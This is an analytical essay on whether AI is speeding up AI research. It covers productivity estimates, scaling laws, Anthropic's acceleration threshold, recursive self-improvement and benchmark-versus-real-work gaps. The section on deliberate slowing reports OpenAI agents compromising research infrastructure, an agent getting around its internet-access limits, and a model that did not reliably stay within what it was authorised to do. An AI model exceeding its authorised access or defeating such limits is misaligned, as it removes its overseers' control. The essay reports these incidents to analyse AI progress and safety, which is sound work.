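Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

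The polls and the benchmarks can nevertheless both be right. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, a job that used to take 100 hours takes just under 50, with 45 hours for the unchanged part and 4.6 for the rest. The work as a whole then goes about twice as fast. The 55% is the share that would reconcile the two figures, not a measurement. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of work that AI accelerates and on how much faster that share becomes.

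| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20.0 |

If AI can do 55% of the work, the whole job can become only 2.2 times as fast, even if AI does its part instantly. Doubling the speedup on those tasks from 6-fold to 12-fold makes the whole job about 9% faster. Raising the share of the work AI can do from 55% to 75% adds much more. The overall pace of research therefore depends heavily on the parts done without AI, such as choosing questions and waiting for experiments to finish.

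Progress also speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments need compute as well as people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026, estimated that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if staff worked 4 times as fast. If progress scales as a constant power of labour speed, those numbers imply an exponent of about 0.4, and doubling the pace of progress would require staff to work between five and six times as fast. Redwood's best guess at the time was that staff were working only about 1.55 times as fast, and it doubted employees' higher estimates. Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic who studies risks from AI, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, but he now says he was seriously wrong.

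Another estimate is based on how much code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) nevertheless argued that the figure implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output.

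He first considers a case in which coding takes half of a researcher's time and every line of code needs a fixed amount of planning and analysis. If coding then took no time, the researcher could spend all day on planning and analysis and would produce twice as much, including twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is far too large for that model, so coding and other work must be at least partly interchangeable. For example, a researcher might try several versions of an experiment instead of working out in advance which is best. If research output were the geometric mean of coding and other work, eight times the code with no change in other work would give √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

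Kwa assumes that today's code is as valuable and concise as code people wrote before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on his post described a case where that assumption fails, in which the commenter's team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Extra code of that kind increases the amount of code without helping research much.

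### How much research AI does on its own

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people. Employees still make the most important contributions to training new models. But there were some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own, and researchers described early examples of this in several parts of the training process.

Anthropic tracks this change with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so bias in their ratings could affect the result. The share is also a poor measure of the tasks' importance. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still have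 little effect on the pace if people kept making the decisions that delay everything else.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude took on first, but six months of data cannot show whether that is true. OpenAI reports a similar rise in its agents' success on internal research tasks.

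Outside tests suggest that judging what counts as a good result may be the hardest part to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way. Two cases with models that newer ones have since overtaken cannot establish a general limit, but they fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI does much of the work while people decide which of it is worth pursuing.

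### Anthropic's own threshold

Before METR arrived, Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which it would cross when AI sped up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. The company therefore had to judge whether the speedup was above or below a factor of 2, but the data are far too imprecise to show this.

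METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic made that judgement, finding in May 2026 that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

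In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version of the same report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

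In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intended as an early warning.

McCandlish responded in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It had not yet decided how to respond. The filing supports METR's estimate but does not independently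 confirm it, because both rely on the same internal data.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

Researchers call the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems *recursive self-improvement*. If each new model helps more with building the next, progress could keep getting faster without more staff or computing power. A doubling of the pace does not show that the process can sustain itself, because a tool can speed up research once without making it keep getting faster.

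Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the question in a July 2026 note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which introduces a model of when the feedback is strong enough to keep acceleration going. A simple calculation shows the two forces at work. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability makes research *u* times as fast, but also makes the next doubling *d* times as much work, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. If the first doubling takes time *T*, then the *n*th takes

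*T* · (*d*/*u*)^(*n* − 1).

Progress speeds up by itself only if *u* is greater than *d*, meaning that AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder. With *u* = 2, *d* = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next two doublings take 9 months and then less than 7. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so in practice some physical or economic limit would have to stop the process before then. With *u* = 1.2 and the same *d*, AI still helps at every step, but the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 15 and then to almost 19.

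Growth in outside inputs can make progress accelerate even when feedback from AI is too weak to do so alone. In the second example, if extra computing power and staff had made research a further 1.5 times as fast by the time the second doubling began, that doubling would have taken 10 months instead of 15. Progress would be accelerating, and AI would be contributing to it, but the acceleration would stop once the outside inputs stopped growing. METR's estimate that AI causes most of the present speed-up therefore does not settle whether *u* exceeds *d*.

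The value of *u* can also fall as AI improves. In the earlier example, AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast. If the next generation did the same 55% of the work 24 times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by only about another 5%. Strong feedback requires AI to keep taking over new kinds of research work, so the trend in the automation index matters more to this argument than the 12-fold productivity figure.

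Rodriguez says that if the speed-up keeps growing, two years of progress might fit into one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. In the simple model, the time halves at each step only if *u* is twice *d*, and no published evidence supports a ratio that large. However, METR says it cannot rule out much faster progress within the next six months.

METR takes this seriously because it found no significant bottleneck likely to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It considered limits on new algorithmic ideas, data, and compute for training and experiments. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside researchers who expect one of these limits to slow progress cannot see which of their arguments METR considered.

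## The view that progress faces diminishing returns

Researchers on every side of this debate accept that each further improvement of the same size in a language model's predictions takes more computation than the one before. They disagree about how long AI companies can keep multiplying computation, data and money fast enough to compensate. The companies were still doing so in late 2026, though some of the ways they kept up will be hard to repeat.

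### Four versions of the argument

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and was giving way to a new age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, because he thinks they generalise from their training far worse than people do.

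Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between a model's size and its ability has weakened. One of her examples is Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Her argument is mainly against spending ever more on training. Better data and methods improved the smaller model, and they could sustain progress after increasing size stops helping.

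Toby Ord thinks the methods that replaced pretraining as the main source of gains use computation so inefficiently that companies will soon be unable to afford the next increase.

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, argues instead that language models can't reach human-level intelligence at any size, because they learn mostly from text rather than the physical world and produce answers one *token*, or fragment of text, at a time. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but Kwa and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 and o1 suggests that newer models often do.

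### What a scaling law predicts

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. The error is usually the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In its simplest form the law is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *k* · *C*^(−*a*),

where *C* is the training compute, *k* is a constant and *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The second term is a *power law*, and it gives the part of the error that more compute can remove. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed version to over 400 models. Their results imply that *a* is about 0.15 when developers balance model size and data well.

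With that exponent, three equal cuts in the removable error have very unequal costs:

| Removable error | Increase in compute for this step | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 7 times | 7 times |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 15 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These are steeply diminishing returns, but they need not slow progress. Each halving of the removable error requires multiplying compute by about 100. If compute grows fivefold a year, every halving takes just under three years, and progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. If compute only doubled each year, a halving would take almost seven years. Under this law, progress therefore slows only when compute growth slows.

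Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which works out to roughly fivefold a year. The essay attributes this pace to conditions that existed before ChatGPT. Factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch to AI chips, and vast amounts of text were already in digital form. The essay predicts that some of these advantages will run out.

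The formula also can't show how useful a given reduction in error is. A small improvement in prediction might bring a major new ability or no noticeable change.

### Pretraining after GPT-4.5

People who argued that pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains relied heavily on the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model. It cost developers $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it would not top the benchmarks. Within five months, OpenAI had stopped offering it to developers.

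Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from comparing it with reasoning models. It scored 11 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost two years after GPT-4 came out. That matches the usual gain of 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Adding reasoning was a cheaper way to improve models, and it had overtaken this trend.

Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave it more for its money at the time. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Greg Brockman has since said that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, which also mentions plans for 400,000. The number of chips alone doesn't determine the total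 compute, which also depends on how long they ran.

OpenAI published much more direct evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the *log-perplexity* of the company's base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. Log-perplexity, another name for the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

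| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, which Pachocki does not try to name |

The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports the sceptics' view of that period, but the steep fall since then contradicts their view of 2026. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. This evidence suggests that pretraining at OpenAI stalled but had not reached a limit.

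The flat stretch could partly reflect a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for it. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, so an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. Without a correction, such a change would hide real improvement in 2024, but it would not explain the later fall, since the newer models presumably share a tokenizer.

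Code is also a narrow test, because a company could improve its score by adding more code to its training data without improving the model as much elsewhere. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports two further objections. Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft avoided the comparability problem by testing its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that low scores are not unique to OpenAI's training methods.

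Nobody knows the floor *E* for this code, and the size of the recent gain depends on it. If the exponent of 0.15 applied here too, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would be worth about 3 times the compute with a floor of zero, 21 times with a floor of 0.5 and more than 80 times with a floor of 0.6. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, with each small gain then bringing a larger jump in intelligence. If that is right, a flattening curve would not by itself show whether progress had slowed.

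### The stock of text

Sutskever has compared training data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so the central estimate allows for about eight times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend splitting extra compute evenly between larger models and more text. Under that rule, training on eight times as much text would take about 70 times the compute, which fivefold annual growth would reach in a little over two and a half years.

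Developers can stretch their supply of training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but that further repetition soon stopped helping. Models can also write new training material. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard the wrong answers. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 suggests that a shortage of text was not yet holding pretraining back, at least for code.

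### The inefficiency of reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning on a task with a pass-or-fail result, it may write 100,000 tokens and learn only whether the attempt succeeded. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

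The information in one result, measured in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of success. It is at most 1 bit, when *p* is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when *p* is 1%. Longer tasks make the problem worse because each attempt takes more compute but still produces one result.

Ord also examined charts that OpenAI published with its early reasoning models. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute for Grok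 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, so at least one company could no longer make such increases without greatly raising its total training compute.

Bits are an imperfect measure of what a model learns, since one bit about whether a long program works may be more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of web pages. Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more efficient. If a stronger base model succeeds at 10% of attempts instead of 1%, each result carries nearly six times as much information. The lower losses of 2026 may therefore have delayed the limit Ord describes. The best public scores showed no sign of that limit through September 2026.

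### What it costs to use the models

Ord thinks much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to reason for longer. A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026), he found some evidence that agents with longer time horizons cost more per hour of human work they replace. If so, part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that few customers would choose.

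Epoch's researchers reply that the burden is temporary, because later models reach the same score with less reasoning and cheaper tokens. In 2025 they found that the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the cost of running whole benchmarks and found a fall of only 5 to 10 times a year. Longer answers can explain a gap of that size, since a task becomes only about 7 times cheaper if tokens become 50 times cheaper but the model uses 7 times as many.

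The price of the best available model has risen. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra cost $50 thirteen months later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Brockman responds that customers should look at the price per task, which OpenAI says fell sharply with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper even as the newest abilities cost more.

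Subscriptions hide some of this from customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures quoted by thezvi, that a $200-a-month Claude plan includes $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at list prices but only $2,460 worth of the more capable Fable 5.2. AI companies are also heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices in mid-August 2026, and $2,400 a day in October. The increase shows how much researchers value the agents, but it also means that they now compete with customers for the same chips.

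### Chips, memory, power and money

Memory may explain part of the stall in pretraining. To produce each token, a system has to read the model's parameters from fast memory, and a very large model runs efficiently only if it fits in the memory of a group of closely linked chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, puts the capacity of Nvidia's older systems at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, compared with 14 to 20 terabytes for its newer racks of 72 chips. Nesov argues that OpenAI could not offer a model as large as its rivals' until enough of the new racks existed. If he is right, OpenAI had a reason to keep its models small even though larger ones would have been better. His estimates of the models' sizes are guesses, but the explanation fits the timing of the improvement in 2026.

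Power will be harder to expand. One of these racks draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 170 megawatts and 400,000 need about 670, before cooling. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined power, chip production, data and the delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint. Their analysis is the best argument against claims that growth is about to reach a physical limit, although it doesn't address whether companies would find such a run worth the money.

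Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026, at that rate the largest would cost $33 billion in 2030 and about $190 billion in 2032. Companies could pay such sums only if their revenue kept growing very quickly. If the economists Imas and Garicano are right that higher spending explains much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, the company's progress would slow when its budget stopped growing.

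### Whether better algorithms can make up for slower growth

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. With the exponent of 0.15, the removable error then falls by a third each year. If compute only doubled each year while efficiency still tripled, the error would fall by about 24%.

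Efficiency may not keep improving at the same pace, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations one at a time in small models. Ho's estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but these innovations and others described in earlier papers accounted for less than 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore depends on larger training runs and would shrink if those runs stopped growing.

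AI might speed up the search for better algorithms, but public records don't yet show this. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the history of seven efficiency problems, including how fast programmers can train a small language model, how far they can compress a text file and how strong the chess program Stockfish is. AI contributed to two of the records, but none of the seven shows a clear change in the rate of improvement. AI companies keep their most valuable training methods secret, so their efficiency could be improving faster than the public records show.

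*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, centers on the link between compute and algorithms. Becker works at METR, whose *Progress Report* (2025) lists the paper among its projects. The authors assume that a model's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. They also assume that algorithms become harder to improve as the easier ideas run out. Under these assumptions, if research compute and training compute grow at the same rate *g*, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to *g*, and the logarithm of the time horizon also rises in proportion to *g*.

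On this model, if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Getting from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes about 4.4 doublings, which is 18 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months and 35 months if it doubles every 8. Using OpenAI's own projections of its compute, the model predicts that AI will reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies.

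The result depends on the assumption that AI can't sustain faster progress through software alone. If AI agents can replace scarce researchers or design experiments that need much less compute, algorithms could keep improving after compute growth slows. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is some evidence for this, since it shows faster progress without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if that growth slowed.

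### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also slow down by choice, and several did in 2026. OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company paused some further work on Astra, which it thought might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

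In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

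Pauses of this length are too short to show up in capability scores. At 15 points a year, two weeks of lost progress would be 0.6 points on the Epoch index, far less than the uncertainty in one model's score. Monitoring is a more lasting drain on compute. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Even if that 20% applied to all of the company's compute, fivefold yearly growth would make up for it in about six weeks. The shelved release visibly affected the release schedule, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

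OpenAI's data also suggest that restricting one model may barely reduce total research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the computing time allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had received about a quarter of the total computing time, and that the total fell by only around 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measurement of how little a safety restriction achieves, even inside a company that wanted it to work.

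That goes too far, because the restriction did cut work on the model that worried OpenAI by more than half. How much it slowed progress at the frontier depends on whether lessons from smaller models apply to larger ones, and the allocation figures can't show that. The figures also cover only one week and only reinforcement learning.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor and understand their models. He did not suggest a first limit or a date.

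## The view that tests overstate progress in real work

OpenAI's AI agents reach an 80% success rate only on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, according to a November 2026 estimate by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. Estimates based on benchmarks put the figure at almost nine hours. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmarks therefore mislead people about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He had already questioned claims about recursive self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

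The two parts of Naam's argument need separate evidence. If success at real work always trailed the benchmarks by the same factor, it would grow just as fast and reach each level a fixed time later. His figures are evidence of slower progress only if that factor is growing.

### What tidy tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgment that the software tasks behind its time horizons differ from ordinary work in several ways. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that goals at work often change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result was good. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace office workers. That conclusion is too strong, because AI could be worse at messy work than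 at the benchmark tasks and still be improving at it quickly.

A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* makes the same point with METR's early figures, in which the best models had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. On METR's curve, those figures imply only about 3 minutes at 95%. A stricter standard shortens the horizon at every date, but it doesn't slow the horizon's growth unless the shape of the curve changes.

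Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think benchmarks of AI research miss the hardest part of the job. The benchmarks cover narrow tasks with checkable results, while researchers have to decide which ideas to pursue and when to abandon them. They worked with Kirgis and colleagues on the experiment in which the researchers behind two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts at the same research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) explains what went wrong. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of finding a way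 around the problem.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But some of the failures did not depend on the reviewers' preferences. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it, and both ignored strict limits on the paper's length.

Agents also do worse on tests that more closely resemble everyday work. ShellBench, a benchmark published in November, draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, and its tasks involve emails, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that even GPT-6 Astra, which scored best, succeeded in all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks. On one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect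 bill payments 40.3% of the time. ShellBench is too new to show how quickly agents are improving at such work.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's records of how its own researchers use coding agents. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome it couldn't establish and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

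In November, OpenAI published a longer series, with a revised method, for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

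| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, even though benchmark scores have risen fastest in programming. Code for serving models has to work with a company's existing systems, which may explain why skill at self-contained coding problems carries over poorly. The tasks may also differ in length, so the table doesn't show that programming is inherently harder for agents than monitoring.

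According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can show a gap between benchmarks and real work but not whether the gap is changing.

### How success rates become a 16-minute horizon

Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

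A rough calculation from OpenAI's two October success rates shows how the horizon can be so short. It assumes, as METR does, that the logit of the success rate falls by the same amount each time task length doubles, and it treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A success rate of 46% is −0.16 logits and one of 35% is −0.62, so each doubling lowers the logit by 0.46. An 80% success rate is 1.39 logits, which requires halving the 2.8-hour task length 3.4 times, to about 16 minutes. The close match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since his estimate before the adjustment was lower.

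Impossible requests have a large effect at the 80% threshold. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, the same calculation would give 26 minutes for the rest. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% overall. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment does not much change his conclusions.

He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index for the benchmark side of the comparison. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon tended to double with every five additional points on the index. Applying that rule to newer models gives a horizon of about 9 hours, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and one of about 6 hours, 41 times as long as the Google figure.

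Such conversions can give estimates that are too high. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's index to estimate an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the model's horizon on METR's chart is 4 hours. Correcting for a proportionally equal error would reduce Naam's 33 to 22.

Differences in how people measured task length could explain more of the gap. METR's times are closer to what a skilled newcomer would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need. Naam accepts that an expert might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates describe its own experienced researchers, a job that counts as 10 hours on METR's scale could count as 1 hour on OpenAI's. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google.

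METR's own times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen Naam's gap. The gap between benchmark tasks and OpenAI's research tasks is probably real, but it could be several times smaller than 33.

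### Whether the gap is growing

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the index rises by 16.4 points a year, as OpenAI's version has since August 2025, and five points correspond to one doubling, the benchmark horizon doubles about every 3.7 months. Real work would then be about 18 months behind the benchmarks. The tenfold allowance for expert speed would reduce that lag to about six months.

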